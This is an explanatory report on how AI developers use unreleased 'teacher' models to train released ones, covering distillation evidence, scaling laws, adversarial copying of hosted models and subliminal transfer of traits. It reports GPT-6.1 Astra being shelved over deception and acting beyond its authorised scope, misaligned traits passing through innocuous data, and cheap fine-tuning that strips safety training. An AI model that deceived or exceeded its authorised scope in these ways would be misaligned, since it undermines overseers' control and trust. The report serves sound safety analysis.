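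Google had a larger model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, that it did not release. When it launched Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, Google said that 3.5 Pro was already in internal use and would follow the next month, according to Engadget's *Google says Gemini 3.5 Flash rivals 'large flagship models' for coding* (2026). By July, Google had released Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, but only test partners could use 3.5 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models*. On September 30, a Google spokesperson said the company no longer planned to release 3.5 Pro, according to The Business Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*.

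Google therefore had the opportunity to use 3.5 Pro as a teacher for its later Flash models, and its past practice makes this plausible, but the evidence doesn't show that it did. Gemini 3.5 Flash beat the older Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding and agent tests, which could be due to a stronger teacher or to better reinforcement learning.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the specialists

DeepSeek published the weights of its V3 model in late December 2024. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company says it drew some of V3's training data from an internal version of R1, its then unreleased reasoning model. It released R1 on January 20, 2025, less than a month after V3, although a lighter preview had been open to the public since November 2024.

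R1's answers were accurate but too long, badly formatted and prone to overthinking, so DeepSeek did not train V3 on them directly. Instead, for each field, such as mathematics or coding, it trained a specialist model on two versions of each problem, one with an ordinary answer and the other with R1's answer and an instruction to reflect and check the work. Reinforcement learning then taught the specialist to use R1's reasoning patterns even without the instruction. Finally, DeepSeek sampled answers from the specialists and kept the good ones to train V3.

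V3 therefore learned from R1 indirectly, through specialist models that were also internal. DeepSeek had to design a separate training stage to keep R1's accuracy while removing its wordiness. The case is also unusual because outsiders can now examine both models. But DeepSeek built the published R1 on V3's base model, and this version may differ from the internal one that helped train V3.

By 2026 several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Xiaomi, had made internal specialist models a standard part of training, and they describe that training in far more detail than Google does for Gemini. Most unreleased teachers are probably specialists of this kind rather than very large models like Behemoth.

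### Claude 3.5 Opus

In June 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, and said that a larger one, Claude 3.5 Opus, would follow later that year. Anthropic never released 3.5 Opus, as The Decoder noted in its coverage of Behemoth's delay. In December SemiAnalysis claimed in its article *Scaling Laws* that Anthropic had finished training 3.5 Opus and that it had performed well, but that the company had used it to write synthetic data and act as a reward model for 3.5 Sonnet. According to the article, Sonnet improved a great deal while costing about the same to run, so selling the more expensive Opus no longer made economic sense.

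Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, contradicted this the following month in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that the company had not trained 3.5 Sonnet in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model, "contrary to some rumors".

A determined skeptic could argue that Amodei's denial did not cover both models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic released one in June 2024 and an improved one in October, and the rumor seems to explain the October version best. But Amodei dated Sonnet's training to nine to twelve months before his essay, which fits the June version better. He also had a reason to deny the claim, because he was arguing that Sonnet had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and an expensive hidden teacher would have made that figure misleading.

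But "in any way" is broad, and Amodei was in a position to know. He also made the denial publicly, and many of his own employees could have known if it was false. SemiAnalysis gave a detailed story but no evidence that outsiders could check. Unless new evidence appears, it is more reasonable to believe the denial.

### Guesses about Mythos Preview and gpt-oss

Some outsiders have guessed that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview as a teacher for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which it released in 2026. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, a stronger model, because of its ability to find security flaws. The guess is reasonable, but its only support is that Anthropic had the stronger model while it was preparing the weaker ones, and that using it as a teacher would have been an obvious way to improve them.

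System cards, Anthropic's published documents on its models' training and tests, are of limited help with such questions. The May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 lists data that Anthropic generated internally as part of the training data, but doesn't name a model that wrote it. A description that general would cover text from Mythos Preview, an older Claude model or the student itself, and it would not show whether a stronger model had graded the student's answers.

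Mythos Preview would also be an awkward fit for the term "unreleased teacher", because it had a limited release to selected organisations outside Anthropic. But the public could not use it, which is the relevant fact when asking whether Anthropic's restrictions kept the model's abilities from reaching ordinary users by another route.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which it released for download in August 2025, had an unreleased teacher. OpenAI said in its announcement that it had trained them with "techniques informed by" its most advanced internal models, including o3 and other frontier systems. This might mean that those models wrote training data or graded answers, or that OpenAI reused training methods it had developed for them, which would not be distillation. The public could already use o3, but OpenAI did not identify the other systems.

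### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. Internal tests had raised concerns about deception, and the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. OpenAI kept Astra's base model to use in later models.

Reusing an unreleased model's base is not distillation and does not make that model a teacher. The developer takes the network as it was after pretraining and gives it new post-training. The later model therefore starts from Astra's pretrained weights, without the changes that post-training made to Astra. Distilling the finished Astra would instead train the student on outputs that also reflect Astra's post-training.

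The source of the unwanted behavior determines which of these is the greater concern. If Astra learned to overstep during reinforcement learning, returning to the base model could remove most of the problem, while distilling the finished model might preserve it. If Astra already had the tendency after pretraining, a new model built on the same base would start with it.

No published source shows that OpenAI distilled GPT-6.1 Sol, another model in the series, from Astra. The shared version number suggests that the two are related, but it doesn't establish how OpenAI trained either.

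### Why developers keep teachers internal

The simplest reason not to release a teacher is the cost of running it. Storing Behemoth's nearly 2 trillion weights at one byte each would take about 2,000 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H100, the chip Meta used, holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill about 25 chips, or more than three standard eight-chip servers. Maverick fits on one server. Behemoth also uses about 17 times as many weights as Maverick for each token it writes. A developer pays for a teacher's work once, during the student's training, but pays to run a released model every time somebody asks it a question.

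Disappointing quality is the reason press reports give most often for withholding a model. They give it for Behemoth and for Gemini 3.5 Pro, which was struggling to meet Google's internal performance targets by July 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Punto Informatico's *Google lancia Gemini 3.6 Flash, che fine ha fatto Gemini 3.5 Pro?* A model that is too weak for its price can still be a good teacher, because customers compare it with the best models from other companies, while a student can benefit if the teacher is better than it at something.

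Some developers withhold models because they consider them dangerous. OpenAI's decision on Astra is one example, and Google limited its security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners. Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote at the end of July 2025 that the company would need to be careful about what it open-sourced because of the risks of superintelligence. He wrote this about two weeks after the news about Behemoth, but the reports on Behemoth describe a model that was not good enough, and none of them suggests that Meta thought it was too dangerous.

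Developers also have a competitive reason to keep a teacher unreleased. A rival can train on the answers of any model it can query, as DeepSeek allegedly did with o1. If the developer releases only the student, the rival has to learn from a weaker model. The developer also avoids showing how far its research has advanced.

How worrying a case is depends partly on why the developer withheld the teacher. Behemoth was probably no more dangerous than other large models of its time, so whatever it passed to Maverick was unlikely to be alarming. It would be more troubling if a developer withheld a model because it considered the model dangerous, then used it to teach a released one. No confirmed case fits that description, but the guess about Mythos Preview would if it turned out to be true.

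### Keeping the best model and selling a smaller one

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued in a comment on the forum LessWrong in January 2025 that developers would have good reason to keep their strongest reasoning models internal. In his view, much of the point of a model like OpenAI's o1 was to produce training data for its successor. Each problem that o1 solved could become a training example for o3, with any false starts removed. A developer could therefore gain more by using its computing power to produce this data than by using it to serve customers. Branwen was mildly surprised that OpenAI had bothered to release o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1.

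He cited the story about Claude 3.5 Opus as an apparent example about two weeks before Amodei denied it. Without that example, his argument still describes a real incentive but loses its best evidence that a company had already acted on that incentive.

*AI 2027* (2025), a detailed fictional forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, develops a similar idea. Its imaginary company, OpenBrain, finishes a model called Agent-2 in early 2027 but does not release it. OpenBrain cites the model's dangers, but it also wants to concentrate on its own research. In July it releases Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than the internal Agent-3 but ten times cheaper. By then, Agent-3 is speeding up OpenBrain's research, and the public has access only to the smaller version.

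Google seems to have held back 3.5 Pro in 2026 because it was not good enough, and it kept announcing that the model was coming. From the outside, though, Google looked like a company hiding its best model, with several Flash models on sale while the Pro model stayed internal. The Decoder judged that without a new Pro model, Google was losing ground to OpenAI, Anthropic and even Meta. A company that deliberately hid its best model would face the same pressure for as long as its rivals were releasing theirs. Branwen's argument is strongest for a company whose second-best model still beats everyone else's best, which is the position *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain.

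### What developers do not disclose

Even the best-documented cases leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge them. Meta named Behemoth and described its size, but did not say which unfinished versions taught Maverick. The announcement includes benchmark claims for Behemoth and general statements about the safety of Llama 4, but no separate safety results for the teacher. It is also promotional material, and Meta had an interest in crediting the quality of its student models to a giant model it was about to promote. Meta was not always careful in presenting its results, either. Maverick's high score on a popular leaderboard came from a specially tuned version, not the one people could download, as The Decoder reported.

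Google's safety assessments show why a missing teacher can matter. The company did not run its full set of tests for severe risks on Gemini 3 Flash. It reasoned that the less capable Flash was unlikely to reach any of its danger thresholds because the larger Gemini 3 Pro had not. This reasoning is sensible for capabilities if the larger model has been tested, but it would not work for dispositions, since a smaller model can be more deceptive than a larger one.

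Google DeepMind's assessment of Gemini 3.5 Flash compared it with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the company called its most generally capable model at the time. Google told the press that same month that it was already using Gemini 3.5 Pro internally, so it presumably meant its most capable released model. If 3.5 Pro had helped train 3.5 Flash, a reader of the assessment could not tell, and would have no results from 3.5 Pro to consult.

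Developers have commercial reasons to say little about their teacher models, because rivals would like to copy their training methods. Outsiders can therefore infer almost nothing from silence about whether a developer used an unreleased teacher, and denials as specific as Amodei's are rare. Google's model cards do have a "Model dependencies" entry for this kind of information. The entry for Gemini 3.5 Flash is one sentence, which lists Gemini 3 Flash as the model it is based on.

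## How much of the teacher's capability reaches the public?

How much of a teacher's capability reaches the public depends on how much the student learns and on what outsiders can do with the student, which may include downloading, retraining or copying it. Developers say little about how they use their teachers, but they do publish test scores.

The Frontier Model Forum describes distillation as transferring capability from large models to small ones "with minimal performance loss". That description fits some test results well and others badly.

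### Behemoth and Maverick on the same tests

Meta published scores for Behemoth and Maverick on three demanding tests. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. MMLU-Pro covers a wider range of subjects, usually with ten options per question. LiveCodeBench consists of recent programming problems, and a solution counts only if the program works.

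| Test | Behemoth | Maverick | Maverick's score as a share of Behemoth's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 73.7 | 69.8 | 95% |
| MMLU-Pro | 82.2 | 80.5 | 98% |
| LiveCodeBench | 49.4 | 43.4 | 88% |

Maverick scored close to its teacher, Behemoth, while using about a seventeenth as many weights on each token. The scores don't show that nearly all of Behemoth's ability passed to Maverick.

Meta says that codistillation brought "substantial quality improvements", but it published no run without the teacher, so the 95% share in the table doesn't show how much Behemoth contributed. Behemoth added less than two points if Maverick would have scored 68 on GPQA Diamond by itself, and almost fifteen if Maverick would have scored 55.

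The share is also a rough guide to how close the two models are. GPQA Diamond questions have four answer choices, so random guessing would score about 25. Counting only the points above that, Maverick's share falls from 95% to 92%. Behemoth was still in training, and Meta post-trained the two models differently, so the gap reflects more than what Maverick failed to learn.

Other Llama models are poor substitutes for the missing run. According to Meta, the older Llama 3.3 scored 50.5 on GPQA Diamond and 33.3 on LiveCodeBench, well below Maverick. But Meta had also changed the architecture, data and post-training, as well as adding a teacher. Scout is closer to Maverick in design. It uses the same number of weights per token and trained on nearly twice as much data, yet it scored only 57.2 on GPQA Diamond. Behemoth's teaching could explain some of the gap between Scout and Maverick if it taught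 only Maverick. If it taught both, the gap must have another cause, perhaps Maverick's much larger total number of weights.

### What a teacher adds in controlled experiments

To measure a teacher's contribution, researchers have to compare the same student trained with and without one. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), most of them at Apple, made this comparison systematically in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens. The distilled students learned only from soft targets, so that the correct tokens in the text would not obscure the teacher's effect.

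They judged each model by its average cross-entropy loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better. A loss of 2.3 means the model typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 10%, and a loss of 2.0 means about 14%.

Researchers already had formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of data it trains on. Busbridge and colleagues found one for distilled students:

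$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\,\tilde{L}_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $L_S$ is the student's loss and $L_T$ is the teacher's. The student has $N_S$ weights and learns from $D_S$ tokens. Without a teacher, the student would reach a loss of $\tilde{L}_S$ on the same number of tokens. The remaining letters are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their results. The fitted formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%.

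The last bracket covers the student's size and data. It shrinks as either one grows, although each doubling helps less than the one before. With unlimited amounts of both, the bracket would disappear and the student would match its teacher. In practice, the team saw that a student can end up better than a weak teacher, but the formula never predicts this because everything it adds to $L_T$ is positive.

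The formula includes the teacher only through its loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly should produce equally good students if their losses are equal. An outsider who knew only that a developer's teacher had two trillion weights would not know how much it could help a student.

More surprisingly, a student trained without a teacher always did at least as well as a distilled one when given enough data or compute. Distillation was more efficient only when the teacher already existed or had another use, and the student's budget was below a threshold that rises with the student's size. If a developer has no teacher and wants only one model of a given size, Busbridge and colleagues recommend using the whole budget to train that model directly.

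A teacher mainly helps a student reach a given level of capability sooner, at least when capability is measured by how well the student predicts web text. The student could eventually reach the same level without a teacher. The fraction of a student's capability that came from its teacher is therefore hard to determine, because it depends on how much longer the developer would have trained the student without one.

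Meta's arrangement met one of the two conditions for efficient distillation, since Meta was training Behemoth anyway and planned to release it. It is not known whether the arrangement met the other. Maverick trained on about 43 times as many tokens as any model in the study and, unlike those models, divides its 400 billion weights among experts. Meta also mixed hard and soft targets. A formula fitted to much smaller models can't reliably predict the score that Meta didn't publish.

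### When a stronger teacher produces a worse student

A better teacher produces a better student, up to a point. In many experiments, though, a teacher that was too far ahead of its student produced a worse student than a weaker teacher did, an effect known as the capacity gap.

*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) looked for a rule that would give the best teacher for a student of any size. Its experiments cut parts out of language models of several sizes to make smaller students, then distilled each original model into its cut-down version. The best teacher's size grew roughly in proportion to the student's. Busbridge and colleagues treat this as a special case. They describe the capacity gap as a difference in how well the two models can learn, which depends on their training as well as their size.

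In their formula, improving the teacher lowers $L_T$, which helps the student, but it also increases the multiplier in front of the last bracket, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. The net effect is to help the student when the teacher is only a little ahead and to hurt it when the teacher is far ahead. In all of the team's experiments, the mismatch between the student's probabilities and the teacher's grew as the teacher got better.

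Imitation gets harder when the teacher has learned more than the student can store. For example, when a legal document is about to name an obscure court case, a very large teacher might give the correct name a probability of 0.95. A small student may not have room for thousands of such cases. Training still pushes it to match the teacher's probability, so it uses some of its limited capacity on distinctions it can't make reliably. A weaker teacher that also gave the name a low probability would provide a target the student could match.

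The capacity gap partly protects a developer that worries about what its largest model might pass on, since a small student can't simply absorb everything in a huge one. But the developer also wants a good student, so it will look for ways around the gap, and it could use a mid-sized teacher. Codistillation might also help, because an unfinished teacher starts out weak and improves alongside its student, although Meta has not claimed this benefit for Behemoth.

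Another solution is to train a model specifically to teach. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes a teacher with 7 billion weights, rewarded for writing text that students could learn from. Students trained on its unedited output did better than students trained on carefully edited reasoning traces from models orders of magnitude larger. The teacher was also effective for students larger than itself. Solving a problem and writing a solution that helps a student are separate skills, so a developer with a very strong internal model could train a different model to do the teaching.

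### Learning to reason

Web text is plentiful, so a student model can learn most of what it needs without a teacher. A teacher may help more if it can write correct, fully worked solutions to hard problems, because those are much scarcer.

The best-known evidence comes from DeepSeek's work on R1 in January 2025. According to *The Trace Is the Teacher* (TheSequence, 2026), the company had R1 write about 800,000 worked solutions and filtered them for correctness and readability. It then trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights to predict the solutions, without reinforcement learning.

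DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes the kind of comparison that Meta never published. DeepSeek trained one copy of a Qwen base model with 32 billion weights on R1's solutions. It trained another copy by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, coding and science problems.

| Test | R1, the teacher | Student distilled from R1 | Same base model, reinforcement learning alone |
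|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8 | 72.6 | 47.0 |
| MATH-500 | 97.3 | 94.3 | 91.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5 | 62.1 | 55.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 65.9 | 57.2 | 40.2 |

The last two columns show roughly what the teacher added. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, distillation closed 78% of the gap between the model without a teacher and R1. It closed 66% of the gap on LiveCodeBench but only 43% on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of scientific knowledge as well as reasoning. All three models did so well on MATH-500 that the gaps there mean little. These results suggest that problem-solving methods pass to a student more easily than knowledge does, although a single pair of models is weak evidence.

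DeepSeek concluded that a small model trained with reinforcement learning alone would need enormous computing power to match a distilled one, and might not match it even then. Distillation is a cheap way to spread a capability that already exists, but DeepSeek thought that going beyond the best existing models would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

Developers now commonly combine the two methods, so the 2025 comparison no longer describes the choice they face. A student can learn from a teacher's traces and then practise by itself, and its final ability depends on both stages.

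### OpenAI's study of cyber skills

On November 20, 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described an internal study of how cybersecurity skills pass from a teacher model to its student. OpenAI wanted to know how much extra skill a student gains from seeing the teacher's exact reasoning, which the company hides from users.

Every training run started from the same pretrained student, so differences in size or earlier training could not explain the results. OpenAI trained one version on what users normally see: the teacher's final answers, tool use and reasoning summaries. It trained another using the exact reasoning traces. Both sets of data came from the teacher's coding and defensive security work.

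The student with the exact traces usually did better after this fine-tuning, according to the Spanish news site OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). This advantage mostly disappeared after OpenAI trained both students further with reinforcement learning. The student with the exact traces then stayed ahead only with the most computing power OpenAI tested, and the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* is slightly more favorable to the traces, reporting that their advantage persisted "at higher inference budgets", meaning when the student could do more computing on each problem.

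This may be because a student trained on long traces learns to reason at length, which helps only if it has enough tokens to finish. That would also explain why it fell behind on a small token budget.

OpenAI takes the results as a sign that hiding a model's reasoning can limit the spread of cyberattack skills. The results partly support this. The reasoning traces helped the student, and the benefit lasted when the student had the most computing power, which is how a serious attacker might run it. But under more ordinary conditions, reinforcement learning made up for the missing traces. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to hide its models' reasoning from competitors, whatever the security benefit.

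Two months earlier, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) were more pessimistic in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that researchers usually test defenses immediately after distillation and so ignore any training the copier does afterward. When reinforcement learning was added, data that was easy to obtain from existing commercial models improved a student's reasoning as much as the full hidden traces did. On this evidence, a defense probably fails if it lets someone reconstruct roughly how the model reasoned.

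Both studies concern outsiders who copy a released model. A developer that distils its own unreleased teacher already has every trace, so its student is comparable to the one OpenAI trained with the traces. OpenAI compared two forms of distillation, so its result measures only the extra skill the student gained from the traces. The total skill gained from the teacher could be much larger.

The study's choice of training material matters at least as much as its scores. The teacher was writing and defending software, and OpenAI points out that a student trained on many such harmless outputs may learn skills that also apply to attacks. A programmer looking for missing security checks to fix does much of the same work as an intruder looking for them to exploit. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) had already described this overlap.

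A teacher could therefore refuse every request to attack a system and still help produce a student capable of such attacks. Whether the student also refuses would depend on its own training. Checking the teacher's outputs for dangerous content would not reveal the problem, since each output could be ordinary, useful work.

### What students learn badly

Small models are most clearly weak at recalling rare facts, whether or not they were taught by a larger one. A method for solving equations applies to thousands of problems, while the birthplace of a minor nineteenth-century painter answers only one question but still takes up room in the weights. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Karina and colleagues at OpenAI tested models on short factual questions, each with a single correct answer. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 42.7% correctly and the smaller o1-mini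 8.1%, although o1-mini was better at competition mathematics.

Missing facts matter less when the student can search the web. A person with a search engine and a model that reasons well can find many of the facts the model lacks, including some dangerous ones. Withholding a large teacher protects its knowledge best when that knowledge is hard to find elsewhere.

Long tasks are harder to judge because published comparisons between teachers and students mostly use problems with short answers, but there is reason to expect larger losses on them. Suppose a teacher gets each step right 99.5% of the time and its student 99%, and that any mistake ruins the task. On a task of 10 steps, the teacher succeeds 95% of the time and the student 90%. On a task of 200 steps, those rates fall to 37% and 13%. Real models can notice and correct some mistakes, so the actual figures would differ, but near-equal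 scores on short tests could still hide a large difference on work that takes days.

Training on another model's text can even make a student worse. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a post on LessWrong, studies this effect in fine-tuning. In one experiment, the researchers trained a student on an equal mix of two kinds of example and used a label in the prompt to switch it between "mode A" and "mode B". Its performance fell in mode B but held up in mode A. The researchers concluded that the student had kept its general ability but picked up habits that fitted its training examples and hurt its performance.

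That result complicates any test of how much a student has learned. A poor score may mean the student lacks a skill, or that it has the skill but its recent training suppresses it. In the second case, a different prompt or some further training could bring the skill back, possibly after the developer has tested and released the model.

### What happens to a student people can download

Once a developer publishes a student's weights, nobody can recall them, and every copy is exactly as capable as the original.

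A model's safeguards are less durable than its capabilities. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) retrained an earlier Meta model to stop refusing harmful requests, using one graphics processor and less than $200. Its refusal rate fell to about 1% on two sets of such requests, while its scores on general tests hardly changed. Larger models cost more to retrain, but removing refusals only requires changing a tendency in a model that has already been through the expensive training that made it capable.

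Some safeguards are separate from the model and work only if somebody installs them. Meta offers developers programs, such as Llama Guard, that check what goes into a Llama model and what comes out. A company that runs Maverick in a public product has good reason to install them, but somebody who downloads Maverick to misuse it can leave them out.

People can also use a downloaded student to train further models. Meta's license allows this on certain conditions, including that any distributed model trained on Maverick's outputs must have a name beginning with "Llama". Such a model would learn partly from Behemoth, though indirectly, and its makers would not need access to Behemoth or permission to use it.

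Similar chains are already forming elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post claim that Thinking Machines Lab used Kimi K2.5, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Each student can lose some of its teacher's capability, but it can also gain capability from its own data and reinforcement learning, so a later model in a chain isn't necessarily weaker than an earlier one.

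### How outsiders copy hosted models

Even if a developer offers a student only as a hosted service, other companies can collect its answers and train on them without permission. The industry calls this adversarial distillation, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported large attempts at it in 2026.

In February, Anthropic disclosed that roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts had exchanged 16 million messages with its Claude models, probably to gather training data for a competitor (Maldonado, *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*). That is twenty times the number of worked solutions that DeepSeek used to distil R1, although a model may learn much less from a message than from a full solution. The same month, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the capabilities of American models (The Deep View, *OpenAI, Google sound alarm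 on model cloning*, 2026).

OpenAI later described a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The campaign began at a low volume on July 1 and peaked on July 24 and 25, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious requests. OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users and stopped it by July 28, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. The company attributed a core group of accounts to people associated with Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether a single actor was behind all of it.

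In September, Anthropic made the broader accusation that Moonshot had passed it almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's own customers over ten days, using 5,380 fraudulent accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. By November, OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, and it said the pace had increased markedly over the summer, OKDIARIO reports.

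Moonshot denied in July that it created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought it was too soon at the time to judge whether Moonshot had copied his company's models, and that the Chinese government has publicly rejected the American companies' claims.

The dates are more consistent with Moonshot's denial than some headlines suggested. Moonshot released K3 on July 16, as Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* notes, more than a week before OpenAI saw the largest burst of requests. The responses to those requests could not have trained K3 as first released. Earlier, quieter activity could have, and material gathered in late July could have helped train a later model.

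The figures count attempts, and OpenAI acknowledged that the July attempts may not have succeeded. They also come from companies that compete with the accused firms and want the US government to act against distillation. Outsiders can't check the attributions, since only OpenAI and Anthropic have the account records. But two rival companies reported similar behavior from people linked to the same firm, which makes it less likely that either misread its logs.

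OpenAI has since strengthened its defenses. In its own automated tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in November. These tests covered only hidden reasoning, and customers still receive the model's answers. If Javaheri and colleagues are right, a competitor can learn a good deal from those answers and recover much of the rest through reinforcement learning.

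Copying of this kind is a more distant risk for an unreleased teacher, because outsiders can only question the student and can't reach anything in the teacher that the student failed to learn. However, the developer can't control whether the copier's model will keep the student's safeguards. The copier has no obligation to reproduce them and may prefer a model without them.

### How much time withholding buys

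Even if a developer prevented all copying, it would keep a capability to itself only until someone else developed it independently. Comparing the best closed models with the best downloadable ones gives one rough estimate of how long that takes.

Epoch AI (2025), in *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average*, made this comparison with an index that combines many benchmarks. In January 2026 it used the same index to estimate that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Almost all of the leading Chinese models were downloadable and the leading American ones were closed, so this gap also partly measures how far open models trail closed ones. Both estimates predate the most capable models of 2026.

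These averages may understate how far the public lags behind an unreleased teacher. Epoch measures the lag from a closed model's release, but the company may have used the model internally for months beforehand, which would lengthen the public's delay by that amount. An average over many benchmarks can also hide a larger lead in one skill, such as finding security flaws. A general lag of three months would be weak evidence of how soon an open model could match the closed model in that skill.

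The lag might also grow if companies withheld more of their best models. Some open developers may be keeping up partly by learning from closed models they can query, so fewer releases would give them less to learn from. But a company that withholds a teacher and releases its student makes up for part of this loss, because developers can learn from the student instead. A better student is more useful to paying customers, and competitors can also learn more from it.

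## Can a teacher's traits pass through data that never mentions them?

A developer that knows its teacher has an unwanted trait can search the training data and delete every example that shows it. This protects the student only if the trait passes through the meaning of the text. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a trait can also pass through text with no visible connection to it, an effect they named subliminal learning. The final version of their paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

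### The number experiment

The experiment begins with two copies of one language model. The researchers turn the first copy into a teacher by giving it a system prompt, an instruction that applies to the whole conversation, such as "You love owls". They then ask it to continue lists of numbers. A typical request, given in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), supplies five numbers, such as 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and asks for up to ten more with at most three digits each. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything else.

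The second copy is the student. The researchers fine-tune it, or continue its training, on the small set of remaining requests and replies, without the instruction about owls. They then ask the student in many different wordings to name its favorite animal. It often names the owl, although its new training data contained only requests for numbers and the replies.

How often a trait passes to the student depends heavily on how researchers train it. Feng and colleagues used a teacher with a preference for cats and about 25,800 number sequences. The student named the cat 3% of the time when they adjusted all of its weights, and 87% of the time when they trained only a rank-1 adapter. An adapter leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to each matrix of weights, and its rank limits how many independent directions the correction can take. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights,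 full fine-tuning can change 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter trains only 8,192. The team reports each method at the training speed that produced the strongest transfer, so 87% is closer to a maximum than to a typical result.

Direct questions can also miss the effect. Many of the students answered the one-word question with "Qwen", the name of the underlying model, but still mentioned their animal in short stories and other everyday answers.

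Training on numbers might change a model's stated preferences regardless of what the teacher prefers, so researchers also train control students on numbers from a copy of the teacher without the preference. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, using five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The probability of naming the target animal rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points in students of the biased teachers and 0.03 points in the controls. These figures are averaged over all of training and are far below 87%.

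Cloud and colleagues ran two more controls. In one, they shuffled the teacher's numbers across all its replies, destroying their order and their connection to the requests. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), this sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, an OpenAI model. In the other, they paired a GPT-4.1 teacher with a Qwen student, and the student did not pick up the preference. The signal seemed to depend on how the numbers were arranged and to affect only a student derived from the same model as the teacher.

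### Reasoning traces, code and skills

Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in code and reasoning traces, which, unlike random numbers, developers use to train products. Misaligned behavior could pass from teacher to student, as could harmless preferences.

Yanagisawa and colleagues tested reasoning traces on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Teachers with a favorite animal wrote out solutions, and the researchers removed any that had wrong answers or mentioned the animal. The students became much better at mathematics, as intended. Their probability of naming the animal also rose by an average of 3.3 points, but the increase varied widely between models. It was 13.3 points in Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights and only 0.3 points in a Qwen model with 7 billion, which is too little to distinguish from no effect.

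Skills can pass this way too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters in lists of words. They then had this teacher answer ordinary instructions and removed everything related to counting or spelling. A student trained on 11,000 of these answers improved its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student, trained on answers to the same instructions from the model without letter-counting training, scored 26.6%. When the researchers limited both teacher and student training to the model's attention layers, the student reached 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for its teacher.

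The student could already count letters, though badly, so the team also tested a skill it could not have had. They created a small neural network with random weights and trained the teacher to predict the network's outputs from its inputs. The student then learned from the teacher's word lists and ordinary answers, with all digits removed. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. This worked only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. A student trained on the text alone learned to reply with four numbers, but its predictions were no better than guessing the average.

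A student may therefore gain some of a teacher's skill from text about something else, but in these experiments it always gained much less than the teacher had. Developers have easier ways to pass on a skill deliberately, so the finding matters more for skills they are trying to withhold.

### Why shared starting weights matter

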